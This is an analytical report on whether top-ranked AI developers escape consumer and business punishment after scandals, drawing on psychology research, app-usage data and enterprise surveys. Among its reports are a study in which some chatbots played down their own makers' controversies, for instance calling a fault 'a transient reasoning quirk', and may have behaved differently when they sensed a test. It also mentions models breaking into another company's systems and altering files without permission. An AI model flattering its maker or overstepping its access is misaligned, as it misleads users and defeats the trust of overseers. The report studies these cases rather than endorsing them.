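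Trust and purchases are different outcomes, so a customer may stop believing OpenAI's public statements but keep paying for its coding tool. A developer is in the worst position when its misconduct is both deliberate and relevant to the product. Meta's special version of Llama 4 came close to that, at least for people who thought the company meant to mislead them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that decoupling may be especially easy in sports and business, where people can measure performance objectively. Leaderboards provide such measurements for AI. Someone who wants to keep using Claude after a scandal can point to a score that the scandal didn't change.

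Decoupling gives the leader extra protection only if people decouple more when the product is better. If they decouple equally for every developer, b in the shield formula moves closer to zero and all developers lose less. There is reason to expect more decoupling for better products, because people need a motive to look for arguments for decoupling, and a better product gives them one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Neeru Paharia and Rohit Deshpandé, who found that consumers were more likely to excuse sweatshop labor when they strongly wanted the product. But the wrongdoers in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own experiments were all successful: an Olympic champion, a celebrated executive, and a governor who had cut crime. Without mediocre performers for comparison, the experiments can't show whether success made people more lenient.

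The severity of the misconduct probably limits leniency too. Among 213 participants who read about a governor, support was lower after bribery than after tax evasion, although people found their arguments for the governor no harder to justify. *That's wrong but it's good*, a set of four studies about companies, found that people did less decoupling when the misconduct was morally more serious, and that decoupling worked partly by reducing customers' guilt about the purchase. In *When Firms Continue Doing Business in Aggressor Nations*, Deuchert, Böhm and colleagues asked German consumers about four German companies and the decision to stay in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. They concluded that the relevance of the misconduct also affects purchases through a separate judgment of whether the company is socially responsible. A customer who has set morality aside might therefore still leave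 because the company seems socially irresponsible.

### The halo effect

In the halo effect, people's general impression of someone influences how they judge that person's particular qualities. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to like his looks, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating.

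In the same way, people who hear that a company makes the best model in the world may assume that it is also careful and honest. They would then see a scandal as less serious, so the ranking would actually protect the company. The teacher experiment supports this only indirectly, because it showed that a teacher's warmth affected opinions of his accent, not that ability affects perceived honesty.

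A bad impression of someone's integrity can also lower opinions of their competence, and vice versa. In a pilot study for the accountant experiments, the allegation of deliberate misfiling lowered students' opinion of the candidate's competence, and the allegation of ignorance lowered their opinion of her integrity. Kim and colleagues thought this might be because they stopped the film right after the accusation. In the electronics experiment, people who thought worse of the executive's morals also tended to rate his performance lower, unless they had first read arguments for judging the two separately. A scandal could therefore make a developer's models seem worse than they are, particularly to customers who have no test scores to judge them by.

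Researchers could use a survey to distinguish the halo effect from decoupling without waiting for a scandal. If a developer takes first place in a month with little other news about it, the halo effect predicts that people will rate it as more honest, while decoupling predicts no change in honesty ratings.

### When a good reputation makes the punishment worse

Research on real organizations is divided over whether a high standing helps in a scandal. *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2016) reviews both sides. In some studies, highly reputed companies lost less market value after disappointing earnings and less public approval after layoffs, which researchers attribute to accumulated goodwill. Other studies found that famous organizations were punished more heavily because their failures attracted more attention and people had expected better of them.

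The closest parallel to AI models may be cars. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999 and found that highly reputed carmakers suffered a larger market penalty than less reputed ones (a negative d in the shield formula). This counts against the idea that a strong record makes one failure look like an exception, since a recall is usually a failure of competence.

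But the penalty was milder for a carmaker that had few substitutes of equal reputation, or that was known as a specialist. If the same holds for AI developers, the size of a developer's lead would matter more than being first. A developer 100 Elo points ahead might be treated more leniently, while one 5 points ahead of three rivals would not. Egan and colleagues found that the best models have so far converged in quality, so most leaders' leads are probably too small to help them most of the time.

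Zavyalova and colleagues found that the reaction also depends on how closely people identify with the organization. They studied American universities that committed major violations of college sports rules between 1999 and 2009, and counted the rules broken in each case. As that number rose, highly reputed universities received less from non-alumni donors than other universities did, and more from alumni. But alumni donations to these highly reputed universities also fell as the violations increased.

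A business that buys a model because it writes good code has more in common with the outside donors. Zavyalova and colleagues give customers who buy a product only for what it does as an example of low identification. If rankings mainly attract such customers, then the customers a developer gains by ranking first are the least inclined to forgive it. Enthusiasts would defend the developer, but they might have stayed with it even if it ranked third.

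Attention alone can make leaders seem to behave worse than they do. In *Falls from Grace and the Hazards of High Status*, Graffin, Bundy and colleagues (2013) studied the 2009 scandal over British politicians' expenses. As NYU Stern summarizes the work, prominent members of Parliament fell because people were more likely to notice and chastise them, not because they were more likely to push the limits. Regulators may react similarly. In *Attribute-based product reputation as a market signal*, Cavazos, Rutherford and Shahzad (2023) found that cars with better reputations were more likely than others to draw government sanctions as safety defects became more severe and widespread.

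Leaderboards rank models, not companies, which further complicates applying these findings to them. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, found that a product's reputation and its maker's reputation can have contrasting effects. Claude's rank and Anthropic's reputation may therefore have contrasting effects on how people judge the company after the same incident.

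None of these experiments was about an AI company, and none varied both capability and misconduct. Researchers could easily test this directly by describing an invented AI company as first or tenth in the rankings, saying that it had or had not concealed an incident, and asking each of the four groups whether they would subscribe. The answers would give an estimate of d, but only for what people say they would do.

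### How chatbots discuss their makers' scandals

Many people now ask chatbots about the news, which gives a chatbot's maker some influence over how users see its scandals. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their own makers' controversies. The experiment was pre-registered, meaning they filed their hypotheses and methods in advance. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates to ask, for example, whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company.

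Other AI models then graded how favorable each answer was in its language, content and completeness, from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper adjusted for how positive each model was in general and how damaging each story was, so a model that is equally gentle about every company scores zero. A score of 1 would mean that a model was completely favorable to its maker and completely unfavorable to every other company.

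| Company | Favor toward itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the last three are compatible with no favoritism. The Grok models' score is about 15% of the theoretical maximum, but this understates the bias because no usable model could come near that maximum. One of the most lopsided answers came from Grok 4.3, in response to a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The answer repeated the technical-fault explanation, calling the behavior "a transient reasoning quirk". It also praised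 xAI for fixing the problem and recommended no change in the user's dealings with the company.

Anthropic's models doubted that a story was real in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies, according to a keyword search. The two newer Claude models sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made them and that users should take that into account, which no other model did. Finke and Casper could not tell whether any company had trained its models to protect it or the bias had arisen in another way, such as a side effect of training. The models may also have behaved differently because they recognized that they were being tested.

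At most, the experiment suggests that some users get a milder account of how serious a scandal is, and that some of them may believe it. It tested no human readers. It also does not show that chatbots keep users ignorant of scandals. The researchers supplied every story, so they did not measure whether a model would mention one unprompted, and a user who pastes in an article already knows about the scandal.

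Even then, the benefit would not go to the most capable developers in particular. Grok 4.20 showed the most favoritism of all 21 models, but Google's models showed none, and one of them ranked just above Grok 4.20, in third place, in Arena's April table. At each of the four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest and most capable model was the least biased, although most of the differences were small enough to be chance. Popularity probably matters more than rank, because a company's chatbot can only reassure the people who use it. It might help keep existing customers, but someone who asks a rival's chatbot whether to switch would get a less flattering account of the company.

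## Did the public leave after scandals?

Consumers at first seemed to reward Grok's maker for its misconduct and punish OpenAI for conduct that was much easier to defend, but six more months of data change both impressions. In January 2026 Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, and its share of American chatbot users rose. Eight weeks later OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon, and the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT roughly quadrupled in a day.

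Most of the figures are estimates from companies that track apps and websites, and these companies can disagree widely. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cited Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's in early March. Figures from a rival tracker, Similarweb, in Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) gave ChatGPT only about 11 times as many daily mobile users as Claude in April. Claude was growing quickly, but probably not quickly enough to explain the difference. It is safer to compare each tracker's estimates only with its own earlier ones.

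### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok's account there to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Requests soared on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, estimated a total of just over 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error could make that figure about a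 fifth too high or too low.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. On 8 January X limited Grok's image-making to paying users, and a week later it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Neither step covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

Grok's app grew quickly in those weeks. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cited estimates from the tracking company Apptopia that daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January. Grok's share of daily US users of chatbot apps rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) also cited Apptopia but gave 14% and 17.8% for the same months.

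The difference almost certainly comes from dividing the same users by different totals. Reuters gave ChatGPT 52.9% and Gemini 29.4% in January. With Grok's 17.8%, that makes 100%, which leaves nothing for Claude, Copilot or any other app. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, gave 45.3% for ChatGPT, 25.2% for Gemini and 15.2% for Grok, a total of 85.7%. Grok's share of those three apps alone is therefore

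15.2 / 85.7 = 17.7%

which matches Reuters' figure apart from rounding. The same division reproduces Reuters' numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini. So 17.8% is Grok's share among the three biggest apps, and 15.2% is its share of a wider market. On either measure, Grok's share grew by about 27% in a month.

Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. Grok had gained about one percentage point a month during 2025, and Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research company Emarketer, told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason. But Grok gained about three points in January, and downloads surged just as news broke that it would undress people on request.

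The rise therefore doesn't show that the public forgave Grok. Anyone who installed the app to digitally undress a classmate was drawn by the misconduct itself. In the shield formula, b (the effect of a scandal on demand) was positive for these people. Download counts can't show how many of them there were.

Many of the people with the most reason to be angry didn't use Grok, so they couldn't punish it by leaving. Apptopia estimated that 82% of Grok's weekly users were male, while the people in the pictures were mostly women. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller.

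Existing users don't seem to have left in unusual numbers either. According to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026), Grok's US churn, the proportion of users who stop using the app, fell steadily from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026.

### Why Grok lost users in the spring

Grok's downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to figures from the tracking company AppMagic that the Wall Street Journal published and Social Media Today summarized. January is a poor baseline because the scandal had inflated that month's downloads. Similarweb's estimates, reported by Aaj TV, show a smaller fall in daily mobile users, from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. The April figure was still 83.5% higher than a year earlier.

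Social Media Today links the fall to X's decision to restrict some Grok functions to paying users. A paywall would shut out most people, since only 1.9 million of the 117 million people using Grok in March (1.6%) paid for one of its subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). But the timing doesn't fit well, because X introduced the limit on 8 January and Grok's US share was still slightly above 15% in February. The limits on X may even have sent people to the Grok app at first, since the app still made the images.

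Several countries also banned or restricted Grok, and Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026) says this pressure forced xAI to limit the image features. But foreign bans can't explain the decline in the United States, where Similarweb estimates that daily mobile use fell by 15.6% between March and April, compared with 12.5% worldwide.

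Fading curiosity fits the timing better. Apptopia's monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found in its May edition that about half of casual AI users drop off in any given month. If 100 casual users had installed Grok in January and left at that rate, about 50 would have remained in February, 25 in March and 12 or 13 in April. In July, Apptopia noted that frequent users made up a growing share of Grok's audience, a sign that casual users were leaving.

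Fading curiosity should only have returned Grok to its old level, but it fell further. Sensor Tower estimated that downloads in April and May were 22% lower than a year before, according to Barchart (2026). Apptopia put Grok's US share at 8.7% in June, down from 12.0% in December, but part of that drop came from adding Meta's chatbot to the total after December. *GenAI Chatbots*, the August brief (Blacker, 2026), reports that Meta AI had 15% of daily users in June. Excluding Meta AI raises Grok's June share to about 10%, still below its December share.

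Competition probably explains some of the rest. Between March and April, Grok lost 1.7 million daily mobile users worldwide while Claude gained 7 million, according to Similarweb. By May, 11.1% of Grok's US users also used Claude, an overlap that had grown 171% since the start of the year, according to Apptopia. Apptopia also found that Grok users who installed Claude or ChatGPT spent more time in Grok over the next 30 days. That seems to count against this explanation, but the figure is an average per daily user, so it excludes anyone who gave up Grok completely.

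Disgust at the images may also have contributed, but it should have made established users leave in January, when the pictures were all over X, and churn was low that quarter. It could also have discouraged people from joining, which churn figures don't measure. A chatbot can lose users without such a scandal. Grok's daily US users fell by 28.2% from April to June, while those of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app fell by 84% between March and July, according to Apptopia.

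Grok's decline paused in August, when SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6. US downloads rose by 16.6% that month and daily users by 1.9%, their first increase since February.

An earlier Grok scandal had even less visible effect on the data. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. Apptopia's figures show that churn fell that summer, but they cover whole quarters, so a brief exodus in July might not show up. Other factors may also have lowered churn. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same week, and churn tends to fall as an app gets older because the least attached users leave early. The figures rule out a mass departure that lasted for months, but not a smaller one.

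### ChatGPT and the Pentagon

OpenAI's case involved a contested decision by the company, not new behavior by its model. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary called the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million.

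Altman said the contract contained the same core limits Anthropic had asked for, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Critics thought OpenAI was being opportunistic, since Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position before OpenAI took Anthropic's place. People who believed Altman, or who wanted the military to have the best AI, had little reason to see any misconduct.

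Users who objected spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to moving to Claude. On Saturday 28 February, Sensor Tower recorded a 295% rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT from the day before. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day.

A 295% rise means that about four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. Sensor Tower did not say how many people that was, so we can't tell from the percentage what share of its users ChatGPT lost. For example, if one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, about four in 1,000 would have deleted it that Saturday.

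The uninstalls did continue. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), using Sensor Tower's data, reported that they peaked in the week of 9–15 March at roughly 200% above the app's average, or three times the normal level. In the invented example, ChatGPT would lose about an extra 3% of its users over sixteen days at that level. That would be a real loss, but much smaller than "295%" suggests. People who delete an app can also reinstall it or keep using the website.

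The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less than the number deleting it. Its daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Lee reports that they were only 2% lower than the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

Claude's first place in the App Store reflected new downloads, not how many people used the app, and most Americans who wanted ChatGPT already had it. In Sensor Tower's data, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then led every day until at least June.

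### How much of Claude's rise came from the dispute?

Claude was already growing before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January, before Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic's ads raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, and Claude stayed among the ten most downloaded apps afterwards. Apptopia concluded in its March brief that Claude's success was largely due to a better product and advertising, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny".

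Sensor Tower attributes more of the rise to the dispute, and the daily figures support this. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained 9% over the same period, so a general rush to chatbots can't explain a jump that large.

Monthly figures give more support to Apptopia's view. Claude's share of daily US users rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February and 10% in March. That is growth of roughly two and a half times in each month, although only the last two days of February came after Anthropic's refusal. However, fast growth is easier from a small base, so Claude's growth might have slowed in March without the dispute. The dispute clearly brought Claude a burst of new users, but these figures can't show how many of March's gains it would have made anyway. The card records in which Anthropic's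 share of consumers tripled between January and April can't show this either.

### Three and six months later

ChatGPT's share of daily US app users had already been falling for months, from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February, mostly to Gemini's benefit. It lost about three points in the last month of that period, before the Pentagon deal could have had much effect. It lost about three more in March, when Apptopia put it at 38.7%, and less than one in April.

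The boycott reduced ChatGPT's share by about three points if the share would otherwise have held steady in March, and by almost nothing if the earlier decline would have continued at the same speed. The true loss is probably somewhere in between, and either way it was small for a company with well over a third of the market.

Three months after the deal, ChatGPT had 12% fewer daily app users in the United States than at the start of the year, while Claude had about twelve times as many as before. By August, almost six months after the deal, Claude's daily US users were 12.4% below their June peak, and its share had fallen from 16.6% in July to 14.4%. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Claude did better on the web, with 14.8% of US visits to chatbot sites in October, close behind Gemini's 16.5%.

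ChatGPT's worldwide audience kept growing. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in late February, 1 billion in August and about 1.2 billion in November. But the research company Graphite found that ChatGPT's web and app sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026, then climbed to a record in September (EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)). Growth abroad could hide losses among Americans, who had more reason to care about a contract with their own government.

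| Product and measure | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, share of daily US app users | Kantrowitz; Apptopia | 12.0% (December) | 15.2% (January), 13.5% (March) |
| Grok, monthly downloads | Social Media Today | Over 20 million (January, during the scandal) | 8.3 million (April) |
| ChatGPT, share of daily US app users | Apptopia; Apptopia | 42% (February) | 38.7% (March), 38.1% (April) |
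| ChatGPT, weekly users worldwide | International Business Times | 900 million (February) | 1 billion (August), 1.2 billion (November) |
| Claude, share of daily US app users | Apptopia; Apptopia | About 4% (February) | 10% (March), 14.4% (August) |

Many people who tried Claude did not give up ChatGPT. In January, 58.3% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT, and by May 65.8% did. If most newcomers had deleted ChatGPT in protest, that share should have fallen. Huang writes that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. That can also be true if they were a minority of Claude's new users.

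Some people who kept both apps still used ChatGPT less. Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who installed Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following 30 days. In the three other pairs of apps it studied, people spent more time in the old app after installing the new one. Apptopia did not ask people why, so the drop could be a mild protest, or Claude may have been better at some of their tasks.

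### Rankings and alternatives

Neither scandal involved the developer at the top of the rankings. In Arena's April table, a few weeks after the Pentagon deal, Grok was fourth and the best GPT model sixth, both behind Claude. Claude was also ahead in programming by June, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% (PitchBook, 2026). ChatGPT kept hundreds of millions of users without a lead in capability, so its fame and people's habits better explain why they stayed.

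Grok lost 28.2% of its daily US users in the two months to June, while ChatGPT lost 12% in the first five months of the year. If ranking alone decided how well a developer came through a scandal, Grok, in fourth place, should have done slightly better than ChatGPT, in sixth. But we can't estimate d from this comparison, because the scandals were not equally severe and the gap between fourth and sixth place may have been tiny.

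The alternatives available to customers probably mattered more than rank. Anthropic was an obvious choice for people who wanted to boycott ChatGPT, because it had just refused the Pentagon's terms. Its chatbot also ranked higher, and the company had recently released a tool for importing a user's memory (the details a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations), so people gave up very little by switching.

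The experiments on moral decoupling suggest that people easily overlook misconduct unrelated to the product, and a military contract has nothing to do with how well ChatGPT answers questions. Most ChatGPT users did carry on as before. The contract may have caused such a visible reaction because those who objected could act on their objection while losing almost nothing.

People who objected to Grok's images also had good alternatives, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. For a few weeks, though, Grok made images that its main competitors would not, and people who wanted them had no good alternative. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that "nudifying" tools already existed but had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use.

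### What Americans say about AI

Americans have become more worried about AI even as its use has grown. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Apptopia's September brief cites a Pew poll in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and a Gallup poll in which 71% opposed a data center in their area. Yet Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours in AI apps in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier.

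People can hold these attitudes and still use AI heavily. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would lose a useful tool by deleting ChatGPT, without slowing AI down. Apptopia similarly suggests that many people may sympathize with the opposition to AI but fear falling behind without it.

Growth has also become less even. Worldwide downloads of the main chatbot apps were about 2% lower in July 2026 than in July 2025, the first year-on-year fall. In the United States, daily users of the apps Apptopia tracks, excluding Copilot, fell for three months in a row and in August were 13.9% below their May peak. Time per user, excluding Grok, rose by 6.8% in August. The declines could be the start of a backlash or the result of students' summer vacation, but the record number of ChatGPT sessions in September makes a large backlash less likely.

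Polls about AI in general can't show whether a scandal made people trust one company less than another. If trust in OpenAI fell in March and trust in Anthropic rose, the average could have stayed the same. Navigator Research's finding that Americans dislike AI companies also covers the companies as a group, so it has the same limitation.

App reviews are at least about a particular company's product. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on the day after the deal became news, and there were more than 5,000 on 2 March alone, while five-star reviews fell. But angry people are more likely to leave reviews, and a boycott campaign encourages them to. Even 5,000 reviews is very few compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT. A better measure would be a monthly survey that asks the same random sample of people about OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI by name and records which chatbots they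 use. It would show whether people kept using a company's chatbot after a scandal lowered their trust in the company.

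## How do companies choose an AI supplier, and how much does conduct count?

A company that objects to OpenAI's conduct may find it harder to leave than an individual, who can delete ChatGPT in seconds. The company may be using OpenAI's models in its customer service, in its software and on its employees' laptops, and several departments would have to agree to remove them.

A small firm may buy a subscription with a company card. A large firm usually draws up a shortlist, tests the products on its own work, has its security staff and lawyers review them, runs a pilot, signs a contract and later decides whether to renew. Rankings matter most at the start of that process. A supplier's conduct can matter at any point, but it seems to count mainly when it creates a security, legal or financial problem for the buyer.

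### From shortlist to renewal

A high ranking doesn't guarantee a place on the shortlist. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes a survey of 100 executives at very large companies for the venture capital firm a16z, an OpenAI investor. About 65% preferred established software suppliers when these offered a suitable product, because of trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with existing systems. But capability still mattered, as executives consistently cited rapid gains in the capability of Anthropic's models as the reason for using them in software development and data analysis.

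The engineer who follows the leaderboards may not make the final decision on which AI to buy. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of 169 people at organizations with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 83 made the final decision on AI purchases and 55 recommended or influenced it.

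That survey came a few weeks after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Of the 121 companies that named agent platforms they were considering for the next year, 41 named OpenAI, 36 Anthropic and 30 Google. Companies were still considering OpenAI after the break-in, but some may have left it off their shortlists because of it.

Engineers usually run the internal tests, where a developer's lead can be smaller than on public leaderboards. In Marshall's *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026), Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, says that the harness (the software around a model) affects results more than the choice between today's best models. Box therefore tests models and harnesses together. If other buyers find the same, a lead on a public leaderboard matters less to them and is less able to outweigh misconduct.

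Tests can also catch a model misbehaving, for instance by changing files it had no permission to touch, but they miss a lot. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 61% of respondents whose organizations tested AI before deploying it had seen something pass and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Buyers also can't find out by testing a model whether its maker kept quiet about an incident.

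Security staff and lawyers can often stop a purchase, whatever the engineers think of the model. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that data retention terms, which set how long a supplier keeps what customers send it, can matter more than benchmark scores. A hospital may have to reject the top-ranked model if its maker would store patients' records.

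A company can also exclude a model from part of its business. In June 2026, JPMorganChase blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude, two months after Goldman Sachs made a similar move (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*). Local rules or a supplier's own terms can lead to such blocks, so these aren't evidence that either bank was punishing Anthropic.

Supplier reviews cover some scandals better than others. When a model breaks into another company's systems, security staff have reason to ask whether it could break into theirs too. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, treated that incident as a warning to banks even though it hadn't affected them directly. OpenAI's Pentagon contract raises no comparable security question, so a reviewer would probably need a company ethics policy to object to it.

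A company may approve a product but not use it beyond a pilot or a few simple jobs. In a survey of 500 large companies by the consulting firm Infosys and the research company HfS, only 16% had deployed agents across the whole company, and almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks (Business Standard, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026). Misconduct could therefore reduce a developer's sales even if no customer cancels, because companies that would have expanded a pilot could keep it small.

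At the contract stage, lawyers and finance staff settle the price, the length of the commitment and who pays if something goes wrong. They can object again at renewal, but by then other employees may depend on the product.

### What buyers say they want

Surveys of companies rarely cover the conduct of the firms that make the models. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 companies on how they choose an orchestration platform, the software that coordinates AI agents. Flexibility was the most common answer (29%), followed by security and permissions (17%), reliability (15%) and control over what agents do (15%). Another 10% named the platform's fit with a top model, and 14% named ease of development, cost or speed.

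These shares add up to 100%, so each respondent apparently gave one answer. The 10% is therefore about 11 companies that put the underlying model first, though many of the others probably care about it too. VentureBeat describes this answer as "native alignment with a state-of-the-art base model", where "alignment" means only technical compatibility.

None of the survey's answer options covers the model maker's conduct. An executive who refused to buy from OpenAI on principle would have had to pick a different reason, so the survey can't show that such executives are rare. Some executives may have chosen answers about security and control because they worried about misbehaving agents, but they may instead have been worried about hackers.

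Two other surveys asked different questions. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers the risks that companies see in AI, and VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers how they choose the computing services that AI runs on.

| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at companies with revenue of $500 million or more | Preference for established suppliers | 65% prefer them | Investor in OpenAI |
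| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organizations | Highly relevant AI risks | Inaccuracy 74%, cybersecurity 72% | Sells advice on AI |
| Plumb, August 2026 | 107 companies | Choice of agent platform | Flexibility 29%, security 17% | News site with AI industry events |
| VentureBeat, September 2026 | People at organizations with 100 or more employees, and their consultants | Choice of AI infrastructure | 23% name the price of tokens, up from 11% in August | As above |

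The wording of the survey question makes a large difference. Only 4% of companies choosing an agent platform put total cost first, while 23% of those choosing infrastructure named the price of tokens as a factor. Buyers probably care about price in both cases, but in the first question they had to choose between price and everything else.

Survey results can also change because different companies respond, even if companies' behavior stays the same. In the survey that Plumb reported on 20 August, 68% of companies used OpenAI's agent tools, compared with 45% in the later survey that Marshall describes. This drop is weak evidence that the Hugging Face break-in drove customers away, because Anthropic's share also fell, from 47% to 27%. Marshall warns that the figures do not show a trend, because the mix of respondents changes each time.

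### What "trust" means in these surveys

Executives who say they trust an AI company often mean that they trust it with their data. Wang and colleagues report that trust in the leading AI developers has risen substantially, citing among other evidence that about 80% of companies are comfortable using models hosted directly by the developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. Previously, more companies wanted to go through a cloud provider such as Microsoft. The change shows that companies are more willing to send their documents to OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that they believe the models are well aligned. The survey also predates the summer's break-ins.

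McKinsey's "trust maturity" score rates a buyer's own rules and controls for AI on a four-level scale, and the average rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026. An earlier report on the same survey, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, lists what those controls should cover, including privacy, security, fairness and transparency. A company could improve its score by hiring a head of AI governance, even if its supplier had hidden an incident.

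Trusting a supplier can also mean trusting that its service will stay up. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports a survey of 1,000 senior executives, mostly at large organizations, from February to April 2026. Of these, 81% said the effect would be severe or critical if their main AI supplier went down for a week. The report also ranks eight kinds of unexpected change that companies had experienced with AI in the previous two years. Price increases ranked first, and none of the eight was misconduct by the supplier.

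In psychologists' terms, these surveys mostly measure trust in a supplier's ability and in one narrow part of its integrity, whether it keeps its promises about data. We can learn little from them about how executives would react if a developer lied about a test result.

### Why an unhappy buyer may stay

Prompts, tools and tests built around one model may not work well with another. Switching can therefore be difficult even for the many companies that send their requests through a gateway, software that lets an engineer change models by editing one line of code.

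Marshall reports that 47% of companies in VentureBeat's October 2026 survey had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past 12 months while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model.

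While developing a shopping agent, PayPal fine-tuned a model, meaning it trained the model further on the company's own examples. That training doesn't carry over to a replacement model. PayPal's head of AI product said the company later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it had to repeat the work for each new model.

The survey question would also count a company that moved from one Claude model to the next, so the 47% isn't a measure of companies leaving suppliers. Leaving is probably harder than upgrading, since a new supplier may also need a security review and a contract. The survey leaves out companies that never tried to switch, perhaps because they expected even more work.

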